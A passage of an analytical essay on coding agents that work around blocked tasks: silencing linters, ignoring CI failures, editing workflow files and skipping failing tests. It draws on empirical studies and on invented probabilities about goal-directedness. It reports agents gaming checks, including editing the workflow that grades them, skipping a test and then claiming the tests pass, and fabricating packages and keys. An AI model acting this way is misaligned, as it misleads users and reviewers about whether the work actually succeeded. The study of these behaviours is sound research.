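| The problem was real and the developer left it there | 27% | 34% |

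In the middle group, the rule often relied on an assumption that was false for that code. Other warnings concerned test code or generated files. By this count, about two in three suppressions were reasonable, and roughly three in ten hid a problem worth fixing. Most of the real problems hidden by annotations would have been easy to fix. The researchers made these judgements by reading the code, and a developer might have given a different reason for a suppression.

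As with mocks, the relevant base rate is missing, in this case the share of troublesome warnings that developers silence instead of fixing. Liargkovas and colleagues examined the latest version of each project, which contains markers for silenced warnings but no record of fixed ones.

Teams sometimes suppress warnings even when no obstacle is in their way. When a team first runs a linter on an old project, it may get thousands of warnings. PVS-Studio's *Baselining analysis results (suppressing warnings for existing code)* (2026), a page from the commercial tool's manual, describes how to hide the existing warnings so that the tool reports only on new code. The team can return to the old warnings later.

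A suppression can also silence more than its author intended. An annotation on a whole Java class, for example, also covers code that someone adds later. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends making developers aware of this risk and of suppressions that serve no purpose. Microsoft (2025) accepts that large projects sometimes need suppressions but wants them to be "clear and auditable".

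Loosened dependency settings are harder to count than silenced warnings because a changed version number could be a workaround, a routine update or a real fix. A program can find silenced warnings by searching for suppression comments, which have a fixed form.

### Ignored failures in passing builds

A CI build often consists of several jobs, each testing the project with a different version of the language or its packages. On Travis CI, a service that many GitHub projects used in the 2010s, developers could mark a job with a setting called `allow_failure`, which let the build pass even if that job failed.

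*Noise and Heterogeneity in Historical Build Data* (Gallaba, Macho and colleagues, 2018) analysed 3.7 million jobs from 1,276 projects on Travis CI. Of 496,240 passing builds, 59,904 (12%) contained at least one failed job that Travis was configured to ignore. Later work sometimes omits that this percentage covers only passing builds. For example, *Anticipating Future Build Results with BUILDPREDICTOR* (Macho and Stengg, 2026) gives it as about 12% of the studied builds. The full dataset had about 680,000 builds, of which 59,904 is about 9%.

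Even the correct figure is a poor measure of how often developers make the edit. Once someone adds the setting, it applies to every later build until someone removes it. Gallaba and colleagues found 23 projects that had it in all their builds, with a median of 151 builds per project and a maximum of 769. A single line added on a project's first day could therefore account for hundreds of the 59,904.

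Two of the projects show a good use of the setting and a bad one. The developers of rubycas-client, a Ruby package, wanted to support many combinations of Ruby and package versions. They allowed 33 of their 38 jobs to fail, and all 33 did. After several code changes, the jobs began to pass and the developers removed the setting, writing that "builds should fail on released versions of ruby and rails". The developers of spreadsheet, another Ruby project, included the setting in the first version of their CI file and kept it for the project's whole five-year history.

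The rubycas-client developers dropped the setting once it no longer served its purpose, which fits the definition of a goal-directed choice. A coding agent seldom gets the chance to do the same, because its run normally ends long before the failing job starts to pass. Somebody else then has to make the edit that would distinguish a temporary measure from a permanent one.

### Workflow edits around failing streaks

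GitHub Actions has since become the dominant CI service on GitHub. Its equivalent of `allow_failure` is `continue-on-error`, which developers add to the file that defines a workflow. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues measured how often developers change that file when the workflow is failing. For comparison, they checked which files had changed between consecutive successful runs in 100,000 pairs.

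| Period in which the commits fell | Share that changed the failing workflow's own file |
|---|---|
| Between two successful runs (normal development) | 2.8% |
| Between the last success and the first failure | 7.2% |
| Between two failures in a streak | 5.7% |
| Between the last failure and the next success | 9.2% |

Commits that ended a failing streak were more than three times as likely to change the workflow's file as commits in normal development. These figures exclude pairs of runs on the same commit. Developers do sometimes respond to a failing check by editing its configuration, but in about nine out of ten cases they changed only other files.

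Some of these edits must have been real repairs. The 7.2% at the start of streaks suggests that changing a workflow file can break the workflow, and the file would then have to be changed again. Outside changes can also make an edit necessary. About 7% of streaks began without a new commit but ended with one, and these lasted longest, with a median of 8.5 hours. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues take this as a sign that something outside the project had broken the workflow and only a commit could fix it. For instance, if GitHub stopped offering an old version of Python, the right repair would be to change the version number in the workflow file.

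Other edits may have been workarounds. The study recorded which files changed but not what the changes did. If a developer had added `continue-on-error: true` to the failing job, the next run would have succeeded and ended the streak, just as if the fault had been fixed. Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues cite an analysis of 375 failed runs in Java projects, in which 84% of the failures came from the project itself rather than its workflow configuration. An edit to the workflow needs more explanation when the fault is in the project.

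Developers' descriptions of an edit may not show whether it was a repair or a workaround. According to *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), earlier research identified bug fixing and CI improvements as major reasons for workflow edits. But a developer could honestly call either kind of edit a bug fix, since both make the failure disappear.

### Agents' edits to CI files

*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) starts from 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Of these, 8,031 changed at least one file in YAML, the format that GitHub Actions and most other CI services use for their settings. CI files made up 7,817 of the 711,923 file changes in those 8,031 pull requests, or 1.1%. The abstract puts the share at 3.25%, but the body of the paper shows that this figure counts all YAML files, many of which have nothing to do with CI. About 7% of the agents'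 pull requests included a CI edit.

The paper compares the agents by their YAML edits, which ranged from 2.01% of file changes for Codex to 4.83% for Devin. Its other figures imply that CI files were about 0.7% of Codex's file changes and 1.3% of Copilot's. Ghaleb also collected 99,976 GitHub Actions workflow runs and compared pull requests that edited a workflow file with those that did not.

| Agent | Successful runs, workflow file edited | Successful runs, no such edit |
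|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78.4% | 72.4% |
| Copilot | 74.8% | 68.8% |
| Cursor | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Devin | 83.2% | 81.3% |
| Codex | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| All five | 75.6% | 74.9% |

The differences for Copilot, Cursor and Devin are statistically significant. Ghaleb suggests that agents may take more care over these edits or test them more, or that the edits may be simpler ones, such as adding a new workflow. He concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their ordinary code.

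That conclusion is too strong for the data, because the agent had edited the workflow used to measure its success. If it configured the workflow to continue after a job failed, the run would count as a success and raise the agent's score. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) describes such verification as circular. Running the old workflow on the new code would often avoid this problem, but not when the old workflow was itself at fault.

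Ghaleb did not classify the purpose of the edits, so we can't tell from this study how many were workarounds. Their distribution suggests that many were not. The ten projects with the most YAML changes accounted for a third of all such changes but only an eighth of the pull requests. Ghaleb reads this as evidence of planned changes to many files at once, rather than repeated attempts to get past an error. In one project, agents changed 810 different YAML files, which seems much more like assigned work than a workaround.

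Human review might catch an edit that weakens a check, but often no one reviews the change. Soualhi and Suleiman examined pull requests from June and July 2025 that developers later merged. Between 4.48% and 4.55% of the agents' pull requests changed both the application and its infrastructure, which includes CI files, scripts and server settings. Depending on the dataset, 43.1% to 56.2% of these were merged without review by anyone else, typically in about half an hour. An agent that changes a program and its CI file together can alter the check results that a hurried maintainer relies on.

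There is even less evidence about agents that silence linters. No published study appears to count the suppression comments that agents add without being asked. Some research describes agents doing the opposite. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that developers use agents to clear linter warnings, and describes one pull request in which an agent extended a linter to cover more code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that agents read about as much text after researchers removed suppression comments and notes such as "TODO" from projects. This result does not show whether an agent that sees many suppressions will add more of its own.

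### When the prompt asks for the suppression

Researchers have counted agents' suppressions in only two systems, and both were built to produce them. These systems show that an agent may use a workaround because somebody asked for it, rather than only because it recalled a fix or chose the workaround itself to reach a goal.

Joos and colleagues built CodeCureAgent, which handles SonarQube warnings in two stages. First, an agent investigates a warning and decides whether it is a real problem or a false alarm. It considers whether the rule applies, whether the developer may have violated it on purpose, and whether a fix is possible without breaking the program. Then the agent fixes a real problem or suppresses a false alarm. The researchers prompt it to prefer the comment `//NOSONAR` for suppression, which silences warnings on a single line.

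The scaffold limits the second stage further. An agent fixing a problem can search the project and read the linter's documentation, but an agent suppressing a false alarm has only three tools, for reading lines, writing an edit and declaring itself finished. It can do little except suppress the warning. A reader who saw only the resulting commit, with its `//NOSONAR` comment, could easily think the agent had silenced the warning to avoid fixing a problem.

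Joos and colleagues ran the system on 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. It classed 304 warnings as false alarms and silenced 303 of them. In a manual check of 100 of the false-alarm verdicts, 19 were wrong, meaning the agent had hidden a problem it should have fixed.

Those 19 errors are only weak evidence that the agent preferred to hide problems, because it made the opposite error at a similar rate. The same check covered 191 warnings that the agent had classed as real, and five of them were false alarms. Overall, the agent dismissed 19 of 205 real problems (9%) and took five of 86 false alarms for real problems (6%). It leaned only slightly towards suppression, and with so few errors the difference could easily be chance.

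The scaffold can also affect when the agent acts. If an agent that is fixing a problem has five or fewer turns left, the scaffold adds a message strongly urging it to produce a fix. Someone reading the record of the agent's commands might see thirty turns of investigation followed by a sudden edit and think the agent had changed strategy, when it may only have followed the message.

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system that instructs its agents to suppress a type error when fixing it could change how the program behaves. The system adds type information to old JavaScript programs so that the type checker of TypeScript, a typed version of the language, can examine them. The agents must not change a program's behavior, and after every edit the scaffold compares the working code with the original and alerts the agent to any difference. For example, JavaScript will multiply the text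 "5" by 2 and get 10, which the type checker rejects. The prompt instructs the agent to leave such a line alone and put the comment `@ts-expect-error` above it, with an explanation. If the agent thinks the line contains a real bug, it marks the line for a person to review.

Pohle tested the system, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on two company programs with a total of 633 type errors. On average over three runs, the agents added 383 suppressions that were needed to clear the errors and 26 that were avoidable. Most of these comments were what the developer's prompt asked for, though without that prompt they would look like a clear case of hiding faults. The comments are also useful because `@ts-expect-error` causes its own error once the line beneath it no longer has one, so developers can tell when a suppression is no longer needed.

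We can learn more about the agents from the 26 avoidable suppressions than from the other 383. In some cases, one bug caused errors in several places, and the agent silenced each error instead of fixing the bug, though the instructions did not call for this. The agent may have followed a habit of putting the comment wherever the error appears, or it may have been aiming for the right result but failed to trace the cause.

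### How an instruction changes the evidence

An instruction to suppress false alarms brings the likelihood ratio close to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent acting from habit silences a false alarm 60% of the time, and an agent that wants correct code does so 90% of the time. Suppression then favours the second explanation by a ratio of 1.5. If the prompt tells the agent to suppress false alarms, both might do so 98% of the time, and suppression would favour neither explanation. The agent may still have a goal, such as carrying out its instructions, but the suppression is not evidence that it would have chosen this method without the instruction.

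Instructions can also make a workaround more informative. If a project's instruction file forbids `# type: ignore` and an agent adds one anyway, it can't have been following instructions. It may have acted out of strong habit, prioritized passing the check over following the rule, or lost the rule from its prompt during a long session. The trajectory could at least rule out that the rule was lost.

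Interpreting a configuration edit therefore requires reading the user's request, the project's instruction files and the scaffold, including its tools and the messages it inserts. Public pull requests, such as the 2,383 with CI edits in Ghaleb's data, seldom contain all of this.

In the invented example, the user asked the agent to make the tests pass. Configuring the test runner to ignore the failed import would have literally met that request. If the user had asked for a script that prints the right totals, the same edit would be harder to attribute to what the user asked for.

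## Skipping, disabling or deleting failing tests

The agent's last move in the invented example was to add a line that skips the test whenever the package is missing. In pytest, this could be a line near the top of the test file:

```python
pytest.importorskip("pandas")
```

When pytest reaches this line, it tries to import pandas. If the import works, the tests run as usual. If it fails, pytest skips every test in the file and reports a skip instead of an error. The script still cannot run on this machine, but the test results no longer show it.

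This line removes the failure, while the option to continue past import errors could not have helped the agent. It is also a standard fix, since pytest's developers provide the function for tests whose package may be missing. An agent could easily have learned this fix along with the error.

### Switches that the frameworks provide

Developers sometimes have ordinary reasons to switch tests off, so test frameworks let them. A test of Windows file names doesn't apply on Linux, and a test of an optional feature can't run unless the package it needs is installed. Some ways of switching tests off are easier to notice in the results than others.

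| Way to switch a test off | What the results show |
|---|---|
| `@pytest.mark.skip` (pytest) | A skipped test |
| `pytest.importorskip` (pytest) | A skip, but only where the package is missing |
| `@pytest.mark.xfail` (pytest) | An expected failure, which does not fail the run |
| `@Ignore` or `@Disabled` (JUnit, for Java) | A skipped test |
| Commenting the test out or deleting it | Nothing |

Toolmakers accept the practice but try to limit it. JetBrains' *JUnit test annotated with '@Ignore'/'@Disabled'*, a help page for the company's programming tools, describes a warning about disabled JUnit tests. According to the page, tests that stay disabled for a long time are a sign of poor code, especially if nobody has given a reason.

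Some companies automate the decision to ignore flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. According to Slack's *Handling Flaky Tests at Scale*, only about 20% of builds of the company's main mobile code passed before Slack began to detect and suppress flaky tests automatically. The monitoring company Datadog sells a service that lets teams mark a test as "quarantined", so that its failures no longer block a change, or as "disabled", so that CI skips it.

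Developers also record failing tests in code comments. *Understanding Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (Nakamura, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,779 comments admitting technical debt in the tests of 50 projects. One reads, "Passes on macOS, fails on Linux and Windows with AccessDeniedException." A model trained on such files can learn that a known failure may stay in a project for some time, marked only by a comment.

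### How often developers disable tests

*How Disabled Tests Manifest in Test Maintainability Challenges?* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 122,000 commits in 15 large, popular Java systems, including Hadoop, Kafka and Cassandra. The commits date from January 2015 to January 2020, before coding agents existed. The researchers searched for four ways of disabling a test: adding `@Ignore`, setting `enabled = false` in the TestNG framework, removing the `@Test` marker that identifies a method as a test, and commenting out the whole test. In a sample they checked by hand, 98% of the changes that their tool had classed as disabling a test did so.

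They found 3,111 such changes. For comparison, they counted 2,615 cases where developers renamed a test method, a test class or a parameter, or changed a parameter's type. The paper's headline claim that disabling tests is 19% more common than these routine edits is based on those two counts.

The order reverses if we count commits. Developers disabled tests in 949 commits, 29% fewer than the 1,334 in which they made the routine edits. The two counts differ because developers often disable several tests together. They disabled an average of 3.3 tests per commit in which they disabled any, while commits with routine edits contained about two. A developer who disables a class of tests after a single failure makes only one decision, however many tests are in the class.

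The 949 commits are about 0.8% of the total. The count excludes active tests that developers deleted and tests in which they commented out only the checks.

Kim and colleagues also followed 3,017 disabled tests to the end of the study period. Developers had restored 918 of them (30%) and deleted 848 (28%), and 1,251 (41%) were still disabled, so about 70% did not return during the study. The paper says the tests that were still disabled were never brought back, which is slightly too strong, since developers may have restored some after January 2020. However, these tests had typically been disabled for more than two years, while the median time to restore a test was 39 days.

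Long-lived skips are also the most likely to appear in a model's training data. A corpus like BigCode's takes its code files from the latest version of each project, so a test that a developer disables for a month will seldom appear there as disabled. Multiplying the number of tests in each group by the average duration that Kim and colleagues give for it suggests that, on a random day, about five in six disabled tests would be ones that nobody restored or deleted during the study. A snapshot of public code therefore makes disabling a test look more permanent than it usually is.

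### Reasons for disabling a test

Two of the researchers read the commit messages, comments and bug reports for a sample of 349 disabled tests. (The reasons they list add up to 327 tests.)

| Reason | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To hide a test failure | 133 | 40.6% |
| As a precaution while changing a feature | 78 | 23.8% |
| To leave the test for someone to run by hand | 38 | 11.6% |
| Because of trouble with an outside dependency | 21 | 6.4% |
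| To work around the design of the tests | 16 | 4.9% |
| Other or unknown | 41 | 12.5% |

Many of the 133 cases in the category "to hide a test failure" were less bad than that name suggests. In 81, developers disabled the test while they worked on the bug behind it, and in another 42 the test was flaky. Developers had decided not to fix the problem in only seven cases. However, they restored only about 31% of the tests in this category after fixing the bug, and only seven of the 42 flaky tests.

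Some developers disabled tests before anything had failed, because they expected a failure. Developers of Flink, a system for processing streams of data, commented out tests for retrieving log files and left a note to activate them once the new web interface supported log retrieval.

The 21 dependency cases are closest to the invented example. In one, a bug in an outside messaging library made tests fail in Apache Camel. In another, developers of the database Druid commented out tests until the date library Joda released a feature they needed. Developers restored the tests in six of the 21 cases. Of the tests left for people to run by hand, 24 needed something that somebody had to set up first, such as a secret key or a database. Matter's agents invented a secret key when they could not find one, but these developers disabled the test and left it to someone who had the key.

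Of the sampled tests that stayed disabled, 68% remained so after developers had fixed the underlying problem. By then, skipping the test only hid future faults. Developers may not have meant to hide them. Someone has to edit the code to restore a test, and in another 22% of cases the bug tracker had no record to remind anyone to do so.

### The rate among all commits and the rate given a failing test

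The 0.8% is the share of all commits in which developers disabled a test, so it is not comparable to how often an agent disables a test it has just seen fail. Most commits come from people with no failing test, who have little reason to disable one. A better comparison for a blocked agent is how often developers disable a test when it is failing. Kim and colleagues did not measure this because they did not record which tests were failing before each commit.

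The 40.6% is the share of disabled tests that were failing. An agent starts from a failing test, so the relevant conditional rate is the share of failing tests that get disabled. The 40.6% doesn't measure that either, and the conditional rate could be lower.

Connecting the two rates requires the share of commits that developers make while a test is failing, which is unknown. If developers disable a test in 0.78% of commits, and 40.6% of the time they do so to hide a failure, then they disable a test for that reason in about 0.32% of all commits. This is only a rough estimate, because the 40.6% is a share of tests, not commits. Dividing 0.32% by the unknown share gives the rate at which developers disable a test to hide a failure when a test is failing. The first column below uses invented values for that share.

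| Commits made while a test is failing | Share of those commits that disable a test to hide the failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 1.6% |

The data are therefore compatible both with developers who disable one in three failing tests and with developers who almost never disable one. An agent that skipped 10% of the failing tests it met would be unusually restrained or unusually careless, depending on which group it was compared with.

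Kim and colleagues studied only changes that reached each project's main branch, so developers probably skip tests more often than any rate calculated from these commits would show. A developer who skips a test on Monday to get on with something else, then restores it on Tuesday before merging, leaves no trace there. A coding agent's situation is much more like that developer's on Monday, before the merge.

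The closest thing to a measured conditional rate comes from a 2012 study of six Java programs by Pinto, Sinha and Orso. According to Milanese and colleagues' summary, when tests failed after a change to the program, developers deleted them more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test no longer existed. Deletion is the right response in that case. The sales script still exists and the user still wants it, so the agent should be compared only with developers whose tests fail on code they mean to keep.

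People's response to a failing test also depends on why it failed. *What Causes My Test Alarm?* (2017) describes how testers on two projects responded to failing system tests. They updated the test or the program if either was out of date, reported program faults to the developers, and debugged faulty tests. The paper does not count how often testers skipped a test instead.

Surveys have a different limitation, because they can measure how many people ignore a check without measuring how often. Sterk, Wessel and colleagues (2024) found that more than 80% of 279 software engineers sometimes deliberately ignore a coverage check, which warns them when tests run too little of the code. An engineer who has ignored one warning in a hundred counts toward that 80% as much as one who ignores them all. The survey result also concerns low coverage, which is a less direct sign of a fault than a failing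 test.

To measure how often developers disable a test once it has failed, researchers would start from failing tests and record whether the developer's next change repaired the program, repaired the test, disabled it or did something else. They would also separate the results by the cause of the failure, because developers might well skip far more tests when a missing package can't be installed than when the program calculates a total incorrectly.

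### Test changes by agents and people

Published comparisons of agents and people count test changes in pull requests whether or not a test had failed. *Human-Agent versus Human Pull Requests* (Milanese, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,582 pull requests involving agents with 3,122 by people, in four programming languages. The two groups included test changes about equally often, in 42.9% of the pull requests involving agents and 40.0% of those by people.

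The researchers then read a sample of the pull requests with test changes, 339 from agents and 294 from people. The table shows the share that made each kind of test change alongside changes to the program's own code.

| Change to tests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Added tests | 68.4% | 54.8% |
| Changed existing tests | 20.6% | 43.5% |
| Deleted tests | 0.9% | 4.8% |

Agents mostly added tests, and people changed existing tests about twice as often as agents did. Only three pull requests by agents and 14 by people deleted tests. Among pull requests that changed only tests, three by agents and one by people deleted them, which is far too few to interpret.

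*Testing with Coding Agents*, the larger study by Milanese and colleagues, compares agents' and people's changes of the same size within the same Java project. Comparing within projects matters because agents in these data were concentrated in projects that changed tests less often. In a typical project, 55.0% of agents' pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of people's. The gap disappeared when the researchers pooled all the projects.

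The mix of changes was much the same as before. Agents added tests in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests than people did, and modified existing tests in about 5 to 8 fewer. They deleted tests less often, though the gap depended on circumstances.

| Where the deleted test was | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| In a change that affected only tests | 4.6% | 8.1% |
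| Among tests of the code that the same change altered | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Among other tests, in a change that also altered the program | 4.6% | 7.2% |

The gap is smallest in the second row. Milanese and colleagues think this could be because removing part of a program often requires removing its test. People seem to do more of the optional tidying, which explains why they delete more tests overall. The figures therefore do not show that agents are more reluctant than people to delete a test that blocks their work. A few such deletions would be hard to notice among the routine ones.

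Neither study gives a reliable figure for how often agents skip tests. The larger one would count a skip marker added to an existing test as a modification, the same category as a useful correction, and would probably count a commented-out test as a deletion. The earlier study lists ignored tests among its signs of poor test quality, but its figures for agents are identical to those for another sign in every column, probably because of a copying error.

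The larger study does measure how often someone removes all the checks that could make a test fail, so that the test still runs but passes unless the program crashes. This happened in 458 (0.79%) of the test methods that agents modified and in 1,658 (0.49%) of those that people modified, but a few projects account for many of the cases. A model that adjusts for the project estimates that, in a typical project, agents remove all the checks much less often than people do, though they do so more often in about 22% of projects. Some of the removed checks may have moved to a shared helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more than developers do, which seems right.

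Differences in the work could also explain much of the contrast. An agent can add a test mostly by understanding the change it has just made, but to remove one it has to work out what the test was for and whether anyone still needs it. Developers may also give agents tasks that call for new tests and do the maintenance themselves.

### What a merged pull request conceals

The larger study includes only merged pull requests and compares each project immediately before and after the merge. Its results therefore describe the code that projects accepted, including any corrections made during review. If an agent adds a line to skip a test and a reviewer has it removed, the skip doesn't appear in the merged version.

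Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, looked at pull requests by five agents and checked whether anyone revised the agent's original test files before the merge.

| Agent | Test files revised after the first submission | Pull requests with tests that developers merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 4% | 85% |
| Claude Code | 34% | 72% |
| Cursor | 39% | 72% |
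| Copilot | 45% | 57% |
| Devin | 59% | 44% |

The first column covers pull requests whose test changes all began in the first submission. For Devin, somebody later changed a test file again in more than half of these, and developers rejected more than half of its closed pull requests with tests. A study of only merged work would miss both the first versions and the rejected attempts. Haque and colleagues could not reliably tell whether a person or an agent made the later changes, and a revision might restore a skipped test or just correct a spelling mistake. They also counted a pull request as containing tests only if it added or modified a test file, so one that only deleted test files would not appear in the table.

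Reviewers probably catch less than these figures suggest. In the Java projects, the median time to merge was 0.6 hours for pull requests involving an agent and 9.7 hours for people's. A reviewer working that quickly could easily overlook one added line.

Even a complete record of submissions would omit what the agent did before submitting. In the invented example, the pull request contains only the line that skips the test. If the agent had removed that line and reported the missing package, the pull request would have been empty.

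Merged pull requests can understate how often an agent skips tests it cannot fix. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 runs, meets a failing test it cannot fix in 50 of them, and skips the test in 10. It removes the skip before finishing in five of those runs, and reviewers reject two of the other five pull requests. If developers merge all the rest, three of the 998 merged pull requests contain a skip, or 0.3%, although the agent skipped the test in 20% of the runs where it was blocked. Comparing that 0.3% with the 0.8% from the Java systems would suggest that the agent skips tests less often than people do, but neither figure measures how often they do so when blocked.

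### From working code to a passing report

Skipping a test can remove the failure from the report but cannot fix the script, so if the agent had a goal when it added the skip, that goal was no longer to get the script working.

Skipping the test doesn't show that the agent wanted only a clean report from the beginning. An agent with that goal could have skipped the test at the first error, since that takes one line and is almost certain to work. The agent in the example first tried four other methods, two of which could have produced a working script. It may have started with the user's goal and replaced it after repeated failures. Or it may have preferred a working script all along, with a clean report as second best. In that case, it changed which result it was working towards without changing its preferences.

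A third possible explanation is that the agent is recalling the order in which programmers try fixes. Programmers usually try to install a missing package before they skip the test that needs it, so an agent that had learned this order would also skip the test last. Training that penalised early skips would have the same effect.

People can disable a test and still intend to fix the code. In 81 of Kim and colleagues' cases, developers temporarily disabled a test while they were still fixing the bug, perhaps so that its failures would not hold up their coworkers. A coding agent that disables a test just before its final message has no such fix under way.

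Researchers can separate the goal of passing tests from the goal of doing the task as written by giving an agent tests that it cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, uses tests that contradict the written task, so an agent that passes them must have put the tests above the instructions. Milanese and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents sometimes make failing tests pass by deleting them or by editing the expected values. Matter's repositories create a similar situation by making the required package unobtainable.

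Milanese and colleagues also describe a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode had to update a project's tests after the program changed. The agents could repair tests that failed, but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the new behaviour. No error message alerted the agents to these tests. An agent that worked only towards a passing report would have had no reason to look for them, unlike one that cared about correct code. But outdated tests that pass are hard for anyone to find, so the agents may have cared about correct code and lacked the skill.

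In the invented example, the user asked the agent to make the tests pass, which leaves some room for the change of goal. But a skipped test has not passed. The agent reported that the tests pass, even though the test runner's summary, which was in its prompt when it wrote its final message, would show one skipped test and none passed. It could have told the user that it had skipped the only test because no version of the package supports this version of Python. The user would then have known that the script was still broken and could have installed a different version of Python.

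## What the five workarounds show about an agent's goals

The agent in the invented example reinstalled a package, replaced it, mocked it, changed a setting and skipped the test. To judge how strongly any of these moves suggests a goal, we need to know how often blocked agents make it when they have a goal and how often they make it when they are merely recalling fixes. Nobody appears to have published either rate for any of the five moves. The nearest figures come from counts of ordinary development work.

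| Move | Developers | Coding agents | Does it keep the requested end? | Strongest explanation without a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinstall the package | No rate | No rate | Yes | It comes first on the usual list of fixes |
| Replace the library | He and colleagues: 8.0% to 25.5% of Java projects, at least once | Twist and Zhang: 1.3% of pull requests add a dependency | Yes, if the results stay the same | The model returns to the library it normally uses |
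| Mock the dependency | Hora and Robbes: 26% of test commits | Hora and Robbes: 36% of test commits | Only if the test is about something else | The model has a habit of mocking when it writes tests |
| Edit configuration | Talebzadeh Bardsiri and colleagues: 9.2% of commits that ended a failing streak | Ghaleb: about 7% of pull requests edit a CI file | Only if the check was at fault | The prompt asked for the edit, as in the system that Joos and colleagues built |
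| Skip the test | Kim and colleagues: about 0.8% of all commits | No reliable rate | No | It is a standard fix for this error |

Only the mock figures have the same denominator, and they include mocks that people and agents planned from the start. The library figures measure different things, because there are many more chances to change a library over a project's whole history than in one pull request. The 1.3% also depends on the mix of languages. In Twist and Zhang's data, the share of pull requests that added a dependency ranged from 0.1% for TypeScript to 6.1% for C#.

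Deleted tests are easier to count than skipped ones, but the counts also don't show what share of failing tests were deleted. Bhatta, Kendemah and Jha confirmed 24,431 deleted tests by hand, from 449,592 commits in seven Java projects. One commit can delete dozens of tests, so these figures don't show what share of commits deleted tests either.

Even perfect data on how often blocked developers use a workaround would only partly answer the question. Some of those developers would have thought about the problem, while others would have pasted in the first answer they found. Their combined rate would be a fair guess at how often a model that imitates people uses the workaround, but later training can make an agent's rate very different from the human rate.

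### A calculation with invented numbers

The probabilities that follow are made up, and only the arithmetic is real. They compare goal-directed choice with mere recall. (An agent that recalls a fix and also chooses it for a purpose belongs under goal-directed choice.)

Suppose a blocked agent skips the test with probability 0.30 if it is making a goal-directed choice and 0.25 if it is relying on recall. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.25, or 1.2. For an observer who starts with even odds, seeing the skipped test moves the odds to 1.2 to 1. This raises the probability of goal-directed choice from 50% to only 1.2 / 2.2, or about 55%.

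Five such moves are little more evidence of a goal than one if both kinds of agent learned the same list of fixes. After the first move, the other four are about equally likely under either explanation, so each has a ratio close to one and the observer's confidence stays near 55%. Fixes on a remembered list are not independent. If the moves were independent, meaning that under either explanation seeing one didn't change the probability of the next, the observer would multiply by 1.2 five times, reach odds of about 2.5 to 1, and be 71% confident of a goal.

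A long series of fixes can even be evidence against a goal. Suppose an agent that recites the list goes on to the next fix 90% of the time, while a goal-directed agent does so 60% of the time because it sometimes stops to tell the user what is missing. Each further fix then has a likelihood ratio of two thirds, and four of them lower the probability of a goal from 55% to 19%.

Now suppose the agent gets past the block by an undocumented detour, which has a probability of 0.05 under goal-directed choice and 0.002 under recall. Both probabilities are small because few agents of any kind would find the route, but the first is 25 times the second, so a 50% prior probability of goal-directed choice rises to 96%.

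| Observation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a goal, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skipped test | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| Five such moves, treated as independent | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| Five such moves from one remembered list | About 1.2 | About 55% | About 23% |
| One undocumented detour | 25 | 96% | 86% |

The detour's 96% probability depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.002 under recall, which outsiders can't check for a closed model. If the true figure is 0.02, the ratio falls to 2.5 and the probability to 71%. The invented secret key in Matter's experiment is perhaps the best real candidate for such a detour. But ordinary test code contains many made-up keys and stand-in packages, so it is hard to say whether 0.002 or 0.02 would be closer.

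### Skilled people use known fixes

Using a familiar method doesn't show that an agent lacks a goal. If a locksmith opens a common lock by the method in the manual, nobody would conclude that the locksmith doesn't care whether the door opens. Developers who type the standard install command usually want the package. If having a goal required an unfamiliar method, a novice who improvises would count as more goal-directed than an expert who knows the right fix.

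This objection is correct, and the calculation accounts for it. A ratio near one barely changes the odds, so a common fix is weak evidence either way. Evidence against a goal requires a ratio well below one, as when an agent reinstalls the package after the test has already passed.

Someone who thinks agents have goals can also argue that skill takes more than knowing fixes. Skilled people choose the fix that suits the case, combine fixes, and stop when they have succeeded.

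There is some evidence that agents do the first of these. Matter removed a component that the tests needed from each of three real projects. All three components were publicly available, and the agent recovered each one correctly. It invented a stand-in only in a fourth project, which needed a secret key that nobody had published. Matter later built a simple setup agent and ran it with two models. The agent properly set up a control repository, which came with a working setup script, in every run. Without any rule against stand-ins, it fabricated a package in all 32 runs on two repositories whose dependencies it could not obtain.

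These agents wrote a stand-in when they could not get the real package, not whenever getting it took some effort. One could still call this a learned routine of looking for the package and writing a stand-in if the search fails. But such a routine has to respond to the result of the search, and the more conditions like this it has, the harder it is to distinguish from choosing a means to an end.

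Combining fixes is less convincing evidence of a goal on its own. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, describes a failed attempt to build Prometheus, a monitoring program. The agent switched among installing the Go language, building the program, downloading its modules, changing proxy and checksum settings, adding time limits and clearing locks on the cache. About 42% of its setup commands ended in an error. Despite trying many methods, the agent never settled on a strategy, and the survey faults it for lacking evidence that its changes were altering the build.

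Whether an agent stops depends on the ways it has to stop. When Matter put a strict rule against stand-ins in the prompt, Qwen3.5-Plus fabricated a package in three of 16 runs. In the other 13, it continued to the 60-step limit, although it could have called a tool at any time to finish and explain the problem. Matter then added a separate tool for reporting a blocked task, which ended the run as soon as the agent used it, and 15 of 16 runs ended with a report of failure. An agent that had recognised the job as impossible could have stopped in either setup, so the earlier runs look more like the agent lacked a familiar way to give up than like it had a firm purpose.

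### Whether the purpose is copied

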